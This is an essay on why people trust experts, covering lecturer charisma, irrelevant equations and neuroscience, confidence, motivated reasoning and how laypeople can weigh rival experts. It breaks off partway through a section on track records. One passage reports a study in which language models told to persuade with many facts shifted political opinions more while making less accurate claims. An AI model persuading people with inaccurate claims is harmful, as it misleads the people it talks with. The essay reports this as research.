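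This study was very small, with 55 people in groups of 11, 11 and 33, and no comparison group heard a real lecture or the same lecture from someone without a title. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the biography, the jokes or ordinary politeness had produced the ratings. Even so, people often cite the study as proof that a good performer can make educated people believe anything.

According to Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the hypothesis of the original Dr Fox study was that an impressive enough lecturer can leave experienced students "satisfied that they have learned" from meaningless content. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new groups of students and got favourable ratings every time. But when asked directly about learning, the students did not believe they had learned anything and had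 just enjoyed the lecture. The Dr Fox research is therefore good evidence that audiences like an entertaining speaker, but not that they believe what the speaker says.

A larger follow-up with 207 students varied how much the lecture covered and how "seductive" (lively and friendly) the delivery was. According to the summary in Discover's *Boys and girls please open your textbooks to page 69*, students who saw a dull delivery gave better ratings to lectures with more content. Those who saw a lively delivery rated thin and full lectures about the same, but they also did better on a test afterwards. A lively delivery can hide a lack of content, but it also helps people learn, so it isn't a reason to distrust a speaker.

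Titles also seem to help outside the lecture hall. Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter*, mapped 7,720 accounts that posted about Covid-19 vaccines in April 2021. They counted someone as a "perceived expert" if their account presented them as a medical professional or biomedical scientist, whether or not this was true. Perceived experts made up 9.8% of the individual English-language users in the anti-vaccine community. They got more likes and retweets than similar users without a title, and the advantage was about as large among supporters of vaccination.

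Liking a post doesn't necessarily mean believing it, and doctors may simply write better posts. Still, this supports Croce and Marsili's impression that people who reject medical advice are often relying on someone they take for a medical expert. The anti-vaccine experts also linked to academic sources more often than other anti-vaccine users did, but shared unreliable sources about as often, so their posts would have looked better researched than they were.

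### Experts quoted for things they did not say

Sometimes people cite a genuine expert in a misleading argument of their own. In *Identifying fake experts*, van Eck, Hameleers and van der Goot of the University of Amsterdam examined 33 false statements about climate change and Covid-19 that Belgian and Dutch fact-checkers had investigated. All of the statements appealed to experts or scientific evidence, and they typically gave an expert's title, field and university or country, as in "Benjamin Singer, lung doctor at Northwestern University in Illinois".

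A few of these people were speaking outside their field, such as a psychologist who denounced vaccination. In most cases, though, the experts were legitimate, but the writer of the statement had quoted them selectively, taken them out of context or attached their words to a false claim. For example, Pedro Facon, Belgium's Covid-19 commissioner, went on television to explain the difficulties of compulsory vaccination, and an article quoted him as if he wanted to jail people who refused. Another article claimed that respirators had killed almost all Covid-19 patients, citing a real research paper that did not show this.

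Van Eck and colleagues warn that 33 statements are too few to show how common any of this is. But the pattern matters because checking credentials doesn't reveal the problem when the credentials are real and relevant, as they are here. People may also blame the expert for someone else's distortion.

### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research look better. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that people there were too easily impressed by equations. He recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a master's degree or a doctorate, and asked them to judge the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts. One was about food sharing among Torres Strait Islanders, and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers.

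Eriksson picked one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence to it. The sentence introduced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Participants rated each abstract from 0 to 100.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
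|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 points |

The results for the first two groups could easily be due to chance. Overall, the equation gave a small average advantage, about a fifth of the 21-point standard deviation between people. Experience reading research didn't protect people, since those who had read more than a hundred research reports were swayed at least as much as those who had read between ten and a hundred.

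Eriksson assumes that people without mathematical training can't see that the equation is meaningless, though he says he did not test this. His experiment also had no version with an added sentence in plain English, so some readers may have given credit for the extra work the sentence seemed to report, and would have done so without any symbols.

### Irrelevant brain science

Deena Weisberg and colleagues ran a similar test with neuroscience in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). One of their examples was the "curse of knowledge", which makes people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. In some versions of each explanation, the researchers added that brain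 scans traced the curse to "the frontal lobe brain circuitry, known to be involved in self-knowledge", which doesn't explain why it happens.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original study of this effect, which tested 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones, but novices and students rated bad explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience. The experts didn't, and they found good explanations less satisfying when it was added.

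Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. In *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) pool the results of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and report that the effect is real but usually small or moderate. Neuroscience increased people's satisfaction and their sense of understanding more than it changed how convincing they found an argument or what verdict they gave as mock jurors. It did not improve their actual understanding.

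Väth and colleagues got mixed results. From 2008 to 2022, they asked 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen to each rate one version of an explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant brain scans lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 but hardly changed the bad one's (−0.04 without the scans and 0.07 with them). However, this study covered only one finding, and the ratings varied a lot from year to year. In their online study, 430 people rated explanations of 18 findings, and adding neuroscience raised the ratings, mostly among people with less expertise.

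Although mentioning neuroscience makes an explanation slightly more persuasive, adding a picture of a brain apparently doesn't. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that such pictures make an article more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and, after adding the original data, estimated an effect close to zero. According to *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, another team found that pictures added nothing to explanations that already mentioned the brain. People may also be selective, since Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found neuroscience persuasive mainly when it supported what readers already believed.

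People prefer longer explanations, as Weisberg and two co-authors confirmed with 322 participants in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. But several studies have found that length alone doesn't account for why adding neuroscience makes an explanation more convincing. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features people like in an explanation, including more causes and even an empty label for whatever needs explaining. An expert may therefore seem to have explained a puzzling event just by giving it a technical name.

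### Confidence, until someone checks

Most people find a confident speaker more believable than a hesitant one. That is often reasonable, because people who know a subject well tend to be more confident about it. Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues studied what happens when the confident speaker turns out to be wrong.

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues asked people to assess witnesses who differed in how sure they were of their testimony. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After participants learned that part of the testimony was wrong, witnesses who had been sure of that part lost more credibility than witnesses who had expressed doubt about it, and the less confident witness could end up more credible. In a 2008 paper, the researchers had participants choose between two opposing witnesses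 to a car accident. They again found that participants judged witnesses by calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy, once they had the information to do so.

This is encouraging, because it means people use confidence as a stand-in for accuracy and will drop it when they have something better. But here the experimenters supplied the better information. When Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, withheld advisers' accuracy records or charged participants to see them, confident advisers stayed influential whether or not they were right. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the record that could have exposed a mistake.

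Someone who comments in public is usually in the position of those advisers. A witness in court is cross-examined within hours in front of the same jury, but a podcast guest may make a claim that nobody can test for twenty years, or one too vague for any outcome to count against it. By the time the answer arrives, the audience has moved on and may never see a correction published elsewhere. Ronald Fisher died in 1962, two years before the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, and Percival Lowell had been dead for almost half a century when a spacecraft first photographed Mars.

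A speaker's confident manner is even harder to hold against them, because critics can't quote it. *Is overconfidence a social liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared people who put their confidence into words with people who showed it only in their voice and bearing. Both made a better first impression than cautious people. When participants learned how the speakers had actually performed, they turned against those who had made confident statements but still preferred those who had only looked and sounded confident.

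### When clarity stops people thinking

None of these experiments explains why an argument can feel complete to someone who hasn't examined it, but the philosopher Nguyen offers an explanation in *The seductions of clarity*. People have limited time and attention, so they can't fully investigate every question before they vote, shop or see a doctor. They need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they rely on feelings, taking confusion as a sign to keep thinking and a sense of clarity as a sign that they can stop.

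The feeling of understanding often accompanies real understanding, but people can have one without the other, and someone who can produce the feeling on purpose can get them to stop thinking before they find the flaws. Nguyen describes what understanding feels like. Scattered facts fall into place, which is pleasant, and afterwards the person can quickly sort new cases, see connections, and easily produce explanations and pass them on to others. An argument that imitates this needs simple categories and a single story that covers everything. It only has to seem coherent until the listener stops examining it, and it has an advantage over honest theories because it doesn't have to fit the facts.

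Nguyen's main example is the conspiracy theory. If a hidden elite controls universities and the press, believers can instantly explain any disagreement or evidence against the theory. One believer in a flat Earth told CNN that the universe now felt "more manageable". Nguyen's other example is the numerical score. Universities judge teaching by test results and scholars by how often others cite them, partly because numbers are easy to compare and pass along. Even a score that is useful for administration can stop people from asking whether it measures the right thing.

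This description also fits some of the experts in earlier cases. Lowell's theory of a Martian irrigation system explained the lines, the seasonal changes and the drying of the planet all at once, so people who believed it had little reason to feel confused. He boasted that nobody had found anything it did not explain.

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to accept a statement if it is familiar or printed in a more legible font, apparently because it takes less effort to process. One analysis that Nguyen cites concludes that this habit works well as long as most of the statements a person encounters are true. But accepting a statement slightly more readily is a much smaller effect than abandoning an inquiry, and Nguyen calls his proposal a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work.

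He advises people to be suspicious of ideas that are too pleasant and explain everything too easily, much as they have learned to be wary of snacks engineered to be delicious. But good teachers work hard to make true things clear, and an audience that distrusted clarity would penalise them for it. When an idea feels satisfying, it seems more useful to ask one more question, such as what the theory would have trouble explaining.

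### When obscurity passes for depth

In *The Guru Effect*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber observes that readers of certain admired intellectuals "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". Listeners usually assume that a speaker has something relevant to say. If they also trust the speaker's intelligence, they blame themselves for not following a difficult passage and conclude that its meaning must be deep to be worth so much effort. Each admirer then takes the others' admiration as further evidence, so a reputation can grow far beyond what readers have understood.

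Nguyen and Sperber mostly describe different ways that listeners come to accept a claim without asking whether it is true. A clear argument persuades them that they understand the matter themselves, while an obscure one persuades them that the speaker does. Obscurity only persuades listeners who already trust the speaker, so it should help a famous professor and harm an unknown one.

Nguyen and Sperber disagree about how people respond to confusion. Nguyen thinks it makes them investigate further. He adds that manipulators can exploit this by making something else seem confusing, so that people examine that instead of the manipulators' own ideas, which seem clear. Sperber thinks confused readers also put in more effort, but look for hidden meaning rather than mistakes. How people respond probably depends on how much they already trust the source.

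The effect of Eriksson's equation is harder to explain this way, because his participants had no guru to admire. He still mentions Sperber's idea as a possible explanation, and people may trust mathematics the way others trust a famous author. The neuroscience experiments seem to involve both routes at once. Few novices could say what frontal lobe circuitry does, yet mentioning it made them feel that they understood the explanation better. An expert can combine the two in the same way by telling a simple story with one step that is too technical to follow.

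### A great many facts

Fact-filled arguments are persuasive too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds about political issues. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers measured people's opinions and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

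Researchers gave AI models different instructions about how to persuade people. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to moral values, and was the most effective instruction overall. It made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Across the experiments, the models that made the most factual claims in a conversation tended to change people's minds the most.

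The more persuasive arguments also tended to be less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when researchers told it to focus on information, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A model told to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones, so this result doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

These figures don't apply directly to human experts, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections at once with a dozen new claims, and few people can do that in conversation. The participants were also discussing politics with a machine, not listening to someone whose reputation they admired. Still, a mass of facts can persuade people who have no time to check them, even without a title, a warm voice or a confident face. A human expert can present that many facts in a three-hour podcast or a long essay.

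Experts may not have to sacrifice any accuracy to be persuasive. Someone who knows a field well has thousands of true facts to choose from, and can fill an argument with those that support one side. Anyone who checked each fact in Fisher's pamphlet would have found most of them accurate.

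## Does education protect against misleading experts?

An expert who misleads with carefully chosen facts is hard to catch by checking the facts. A good education might help listeners notice what is missing, but it might also make them better at defending what they already believe.

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested two competing explanations for why people disagree about subjects like climate change. The first is that many people understand science poorly and rely on quick intuitions, so people who reason well should agree more. The second is that people interpret evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their own group. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about the climate loses almost nothing, because one person's vote or car journeys have little effect, but someone who contradicts friends and colleagues may lose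 their trust. People who reason well have the same incentive to side with their group, and are better at finding arguments for it.

### Skin cream and handguns

Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 American adults to read a small table of results from an invented study and decide what it showed. For some the study was about a new cream for skin rashes, and for others it was about banning people from carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun-control problem, to which the last column here adds the percentages:

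| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The first row has more than twice as many cities as the second, so the right comparison is between shares, and crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control. Many people instead see that 223 is much larger than 75, or than 107, and conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues chose numbers that made both shortcuts give the wrong answer. In half of the versions, they swapped the column headings, so the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

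Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream version, people who scored well on a nine-question test of numeracy (skill with numbers) did much better, and politics made no difference. In the gun version, liberal Democrats did better when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it was that the ban increased crime. This political gap was wider among more numerate people. Kahan and colleagues estimated it at 25 percentage points for people who got three numeracy questions right and 45 points for people who got seven right.

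Their explanation, which they called "motivated numeracy", is that numerate people stopped at the shortcut when they liked its answer and did the full calculation only when they didn't. The result became famous, but the difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

### The later tests

Other researchers have mostly failed to find the same pattern. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand counted one independent replication (in Australia), six papers that failed to find the effect, and three with mixed results. They put Persson, Andersson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) in the mixed group.

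When earlier replications failed, the original researchers argued that the samples were too small and unrepresentative of Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a randomly selected, nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

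People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, so politics did bias their answers. But numeracy helped people about equally whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the less numerate half showed a clear bias, while the more numerate half showed almost none. This result is weaker than the overall one because only about a fifth of the participants saw that topic.

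*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reviews the same literature and also concludes that people's beliefs bias their answers, but that numerate people aren't generally more biased. Studies of news have found similar results. In *Beyond "fake news"*, Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) showed 1,973 Americans a set of headlines, including "hyperpartisan" (misleadingly one-sided) ones. They found no evidence that analytical people were more easily taken in by headlines that favoured their own side. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) studied 504 people in Britain and concluded that reflective thinking probably has little connection with biased judgement. On political topics, it was more likely to be associated with less bias than with more.

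There may be exceptions. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave people in Austria, Germany and Britain a difficult news quiz. Those with more education or higher intelligence test scores did better, even when the correct answer went against their opinions. But on the topic that combined science, public health and conspiracy theories, education did not improve scores, and more educated people let their opinions influence their answers more. Cefala and colleagues attribute this to educated people's stronger opinions on the topic. If they are right, education could help least on the scientific questions that educated people feel most strongly about.

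### Why educated people disagree more

Surveys seem to better support the idea that education entrenches people's views. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of a large American survey to study opinions on six scientific topics. People's beliefs about stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change followed their politics, religion or both. The gap between political or religious groups was generally wider among people who had more education, had taken science courses or knew more science. This pattern did not appear for nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which were controversial but had not become part of the larger political and religious conflicts.

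The evidence is uneven. Only 141 people answered all the questions needed for the climate change analysis, compared with 2,058 for evolution. The evolution question also didn't separate what people believed from what they thought scientists believed, so a well-informed creationist had no good way to answer it.

A wider political gap among educated people doesn't necessarily mean they reason worse. Suppose that among people without a degree, 50% of liberals and 40% of conservatives accept a scientific finding, while among graduates, 90% of liberals and 50% of conservatives do. Graduates on both sides are more accurate, but the gap between the sides is 40 points instead of 10. *Understanding factual belief polarization* describes a similar pattern for climate change. Highly educated people are less likely overall to reject the scientific consensus, but their views are also the most closely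 tied to their politics.

That example can't explain everything, because earlier studies that Drummond and Fischhoff cite found that conservatives with more education were more likely to reject the consensus on climate change. But even people who reason well could show this pattern, as the policy makers did in the computer model of tobacco propaganda. Educated people who follow politics closely may hear more from the sources they trust.

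Drummond and Fischhoff suggest two other explanations. Education may increase people's confidence faster than their knowledge, which would fit the finding that people who merely think they know a lot about science are also more polarised. Or educated people may be more likely to know which side their group has taken. The survey can't show which explanation is right, or whether education causes the polarisation at all.

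Stagnaro and colleagues raise a similar problem for the experiments. Someone who has read a lot about gun control may doubt a surprising result because of what they already know, rather than out of party loyalty. It is often reasonable to check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. In their own experiment, though, political bias remained after they accounted for people's earlier beliefs.

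### Highbrow misinformation

Educated people may also hear the same misleading claim from every source they trust. In Persuasion's *How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation*, the philosopher Dan Williams discusses this using the term "highbrow misinformation", which comes from another philosopher, Joseph Heath. Such misinformation circulates in respected institutions and among educated people. It rarely involves outright falsehoods, and misleads by presenting facts selectively and putting real statistics in a deceptive context.

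One of his examples is the gender pay gap. A statistic such as "women earn 85 cents for every dollar a man earns" compares the average pay of all men and all women, but people often quote it alongside demands for equal pay for equal work. Imagine a company that pays every engineer $60,000 and every clerk $40,000. Of its 100 men, 75 are engineers and 25 are clerks, and the numbers are reversed for its 100 women. The men earn $55,000 on average and the women earn $45,000, so the women earn 82 cents for every dollar the men earn, although nobody earns less than a colleague in the same job.

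The statistic is true, but someone who concluded from this average that the company pays women less for the same work would be wrong. Concluding that the company treats women fairly would also be a mistake, because it might be turning them down for engineering jobs.

A second example concerns groups of men who sexually exploit children in Britain. A 2020 Home Office report stated that the ethnicity of these offenders was in line with the general population and that most were white, and other official reports and news outlets repeated this. Baroness Casey later pointed out that nobody had recorded the offenders' ethnicity in two-thirds of cases. With that much data missing, even if 60% of the offenders with a recorded ethnicity were white, the share among all offenders could be anywhere from 20% to 87%.

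Casey found that men from Asian backgrounds were over-represented among suspects in three areas of northern England that had collected better data. Neither these findings nor the incomplete records can establish the national picture, but the findings show that officials had no good reason to dismiss the concern.

Williams also lists the claim that a small number of corporations produce the overwhelming majority of carbon emissions. Figures like this depend heavily on who counts as the producer. When someone drives to work, one method assigns the exhaust to the driver and another to the company that extracted the oil. A listener who isn't told which method was used can easily think the emissions come from the companies' own chimneys.

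### When everyone makes the same mistake

Institutions such as universities and newspapers rely on people to catch each other's mistakes. Williams argues that this works when colleagues have different biases, because they are good at spotting each other's. When almost everyone leans the same way, nobody objects to a convenient error, and the biases reinforce each other. He adds that people may also keep quiet because they risk being stigmatised for criticising, or because they think a misleading message serves a good cause.

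All his examples favour progressives, and he thinks this is because people with degrees, who staff these institutions, have become more progressive. But his explanation should apply to any group with a shared outlook or interest. The tobacco companies' 1954 pamphlet, for example, was highbrow misinformation that served business, and the misleading test that suited the makers of heart drugs spread even to scientists who took no money from them.

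Williams argues from examples, so he can't show how common such errors are or how much harm they do. He cites a 2023 survey in which nearly two-thirds of Americans aged 16 to 25 agreed that climate change means "humanity is doomed". He blames mainstream reporting, but the figure alone doesn't show where they got the idea.

The word "misinformation" may also be too loose. Every article has to select and frame facts, so almost anyone can accuse an opponent of misinforming people by omission. Williams himself complains that establishment figures use the word in a self-serving way. It seems better to ask what a reasonable reader would conclude from a particular claim, and whether the evidence supports that conclusion. By that standard, a journalist misleads readers by presenting the pay gap as unequal pay for the same job, but not by reporting it as a difference in averages.

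Williams doesn't think people should give up on these institutions. People working inside them, including Casey, exposed almost all the errors he describes. When Elon Musk publicised the abuse cases, nearly all the real evidence he and his allies used came from official reports and professional journalists, and the new material they added was mostly false. A listener who rejects universities and newspapers because of such errors will probably end up with worse sources.

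### What kind of knowledge helps

Making the evidence easier to understand seems to reduce bias. Gustafsson and colleagues gave people tables like Kahan's, but about whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced political bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People were fairly willing to accept an unwelcome answer once they could see it. But an expert who wants to mislead people has no reason to make the answer easy to see.

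Specific lessons can help too. In *Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by "Survey Methods 101"* (2026), researchers taught some participants a little about how surveys work. Among those participants, the more educated rated low-quality polls noticeably lower than the less educated did. Education made no such difference among participants who didn't get the lesson. Knowledge of science seemed to explain most of education's advantage.

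People who know more about science may also be better at judging a speaker's credibility. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025) describes an experiment in which someone disputed a scientific claim. On average, participants doubted the claim more if this person was an expert on the subject or had nothing to gain from disputing it. Only those with greater scientific literacy took these facts into account, and the average effects were fairly small. The researchers told participants these facts, which listeners usually have to find for themselves.

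The strongest evidence that education protects people comes from those working in their own field. In Kahan and colleagues' experiment with judges, professional training kept political sympathies from influencing legal answers, but not opinions about climate change. Training doesn't prevent every bias even within a field, since the forensic experts favoured the side that hired them. Outside people's own field, researchers have found that education often makes them more accurate, but haven't found that it reliably protects them from a misleading expert. A physicist listening to an economist may notice an arithmetic mistake sooner than most people would, but is still a novice in economics and may not notice what the economist left out.

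## How can a non-specialist judge between confident experts?

Listeners who can't tell what an expert has left out may still find evidence about the expert. Goldman lists five sources of it: the arguments rival experts give and how they answer each other, how many other experts agree with each side, how other experts rate the rivals, the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records. Each source can expose some misleading experts, but none can expose every kind.

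| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | How someone can fake it | Who passes without faking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments and replies | Ignorance of the main objections | Debating practice, prepared answers | A rogue expert who knows the subject well |
| Agreement by other experts | A view that almost nobody in the field shares | A long list of signatures from outsiders or followers | An expert whose whole field has the same bias |
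| Ratings and credentials | A fake expert | New institutes and prizes for one side | A rogue expert or an epistemic trespasser |
| Interests and biases | A paid advocate | Money that arrives through a neutral-sounding body | A sincere enthusiast such as Lowell |
| Track record | Repeated failures | Vague predictions, or publicity for the successes only | An expert whose claim nobody can test for years |

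### Arguments and replies

A novice can't judge most of the premises in an expert's argument, but can watch how two experts debate. Suppose one expert has an answer to every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never responds. The novice doesn't know whether the answers are correct, but the best explanation may be that the first expert knows more, and people who know more are more often right. Goldman calls this indirect justification because the novice uses the debate to infer who has more expertise, then infers that this expert's conclusion is more likely to be right.

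He admits it is delicate, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can sound better informed than they are. Levy expects prepared debaters to look better than genuine experts every time, unless the experts can debate too. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, doubts that this source has substantial weight. Novices can count a speaker's replies, but they need expertise to tell whether the replies are good.

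That seems right about live debates. In writing, a novice can at least check whether an expert has responded to a well-known objection. Readers didn't need to follow the algebra to notice that Fisher never replied to Cornfield's inequality, but they did need to know that the inequality existed.

### How much do numbers add?

Agreement among most experts is weaker evidence when some of them simply adopt the others' views. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand disciples who agree with the guru add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, because they would have agreed whether or not it was true.

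Bayes' rule makes this exact. Call the disputed claim H, and suppose a novice starts out thinking it equally likely to be true or false. An expert, X, would endorse H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so X's endorsement moves the odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. When a second expert, Y, also endorses H, the novice should multiply the odds by

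P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is true) / P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is false)

The result depends on how Y reached that opinion. In the middle row of this table, Y copies X half the time and otherwise makes an independent judgement as good as X's.

| How Y decides | Chance Y endorses if H is true | Chance Y endorses if H is false | Ratio | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
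| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Copies X half of the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Judges independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one. Suppose X and three experts who each copy X half of the time endorse H. Together they multiply the odds of H by 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 13.5. If two fully independent experts of the same quality reject H, they divide the odds by 16, so the novice should lean slightly towards rejecting H.

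Y can listen to X and still be partly independent. In Goldman's example, an expert hears X's reasons, thinks of objections that X never considered, and agrees only after finding answers to them. That expert might have caught a mistake. *Value of Independence between Experts* similarly argues that independence is valuable because groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false hypothesis.

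Experts can also make the same mistake without copying one another, if they all rely on the same method. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines that Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the way chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, a bystander should consider the two equally likely, because the millions all used one method and so count as one opinion. Similarly, the researchers who tested heart drugs by whether the heartbeat became more regular could all be misled at once, because they shared that measure.

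### Can a follower's opinion count?

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2007) that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that, on his view, people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If so, their agreement is evidence that the meteorologist is reliable.

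Suppose a novice hears a forecast of rain and thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be competent or guessing. If competent forecasters are as good as X was above, and the novice first put the chance of rain at 50%, the forecast raises it to 65%. Then a neighbour repeats the forecast. The neighbour knows no meteorology, but tracks forecasters' results closely enough to follow 90% of competent forecasters and only 10% of guessers. That raises the chance of rain to 77%.

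Goldman's formula can account for this. Competent forecasters are right more often, so the neighbour is more likely to repeat a true forecast (59%) than a false one (33%), which makes the ratio 1.8 rather than 1. Coady argues that a follower who chooses whom to follow is unlike the guru's disciple.

Barnett thinks another person's agreement counts only to the extent that the listener couldn't have predicted it. If the novice already knew that the neighbour trusted this forecaster, hearing the neighbour repeat today's forecast would add nothing. This gives a novice reason to ask how a speaker's supporters came to agree, and whether any of them would have objected if the speaker had been wrong.

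### Credentials and ratings

Credentials are easy to look up. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) is optimistic about what citizens can learn this way. According to Levy, she ranks speakers from lowest to highest: people with a first degree, those with a doctorate, active researchers, and winners of major grants and awards.

Checking credentials rules out people like Del Bigtree, who have no relevant training. It helps much less in a long-running dispute, because both sides can usually find someone near the top of the profession. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the campaigns that Oreskes and Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt*. Campaigners can also set up their own institutes and award their own prizes.

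Grundmann adds that credentials mostly reflect what someone did in the past. Peter Duesberg, for example, was a famous virologist before he denied that HIV causes AIDS. Publication is also weak evidence, since reviewers accept papers they find important and well argued even when they disagree with the conclusions. Finding out what other specialists think of the particular claim is therefore more useful than counting the speaker's honours.

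### Interests and biases

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A favourable conclusion is therefore less informative when it comes from a company-funded study than from an independent one, though the gap doesn't show that anyone changed a result. An unfavourable conclusion from a company-funded study deserves particular attention, because the funder had no reason to want it.

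Information about funding is often easier to find than other evidence about an expert. If only one of two rival experts has something to gain, and the novice knows nothing else about them, Goldman thinks it reasonable to trust the other more. Usually both have something to gain. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and Levy concedes that scientists want grants and prestige. He doesn't think the pressures on the two sides are equal, but he doubts that a novice who is seriously unsure could work out how much they differ.

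### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still see whether it works after an expert has repaired it. Such success is also hard to achieve by luck. For example, a doctor chooses from thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon could have failed in countless ways. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

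Many claims don't allow such a clear test. Levy points out that a driver can tell whether new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In public policy, people often disagree even about what has already happened. One study linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, while other research suggests that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. An economist who predicted that a lockdown would cause deaths by damaging the economy could look right or wrong, depending on which research the reader preferred.

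The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by asking for forecasts that he could score. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he followed 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. From the 1980s until 2003, they gave him more than 80,000 estimates of how likely various events were. On average, the estimates were roughly as accurate as random guessing, and simple rules that extended past trends did better.

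Tetlock found that the more famous experts were less accurate than the obscure ones. Experts who explained everything with one big idea also did worse than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Journalists may prefer people with one big idea because they tell clear stories and rarely hedge. These results suggest that appearing on television is no sign of a good record, but they concern political and economic forecasts and don't show that famous experts in fields such as chemistry know less about their subject.

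Short track records can also mislead. Suppose 100 people guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, and ten skilled forecasters each have a 70% chance of getting each question right. About three guessers will get all five right, compared with about two skilled forecasters, so a perfect record is more likely to belong to a guesser. After 50 questions, about six skilled forecasters but probably no guessers will have at least 35 right.

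Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer model to show how early luck can spread through a whole community. Simulated scientists try to work out how often an unfair coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and considers the opinions of the colleagues who have best predicted past tosses. Some listen only to the top few, and others to anyone in the top half. The scientists differ in how well they interpret evidence, but they can all see each other's full and accurate records.

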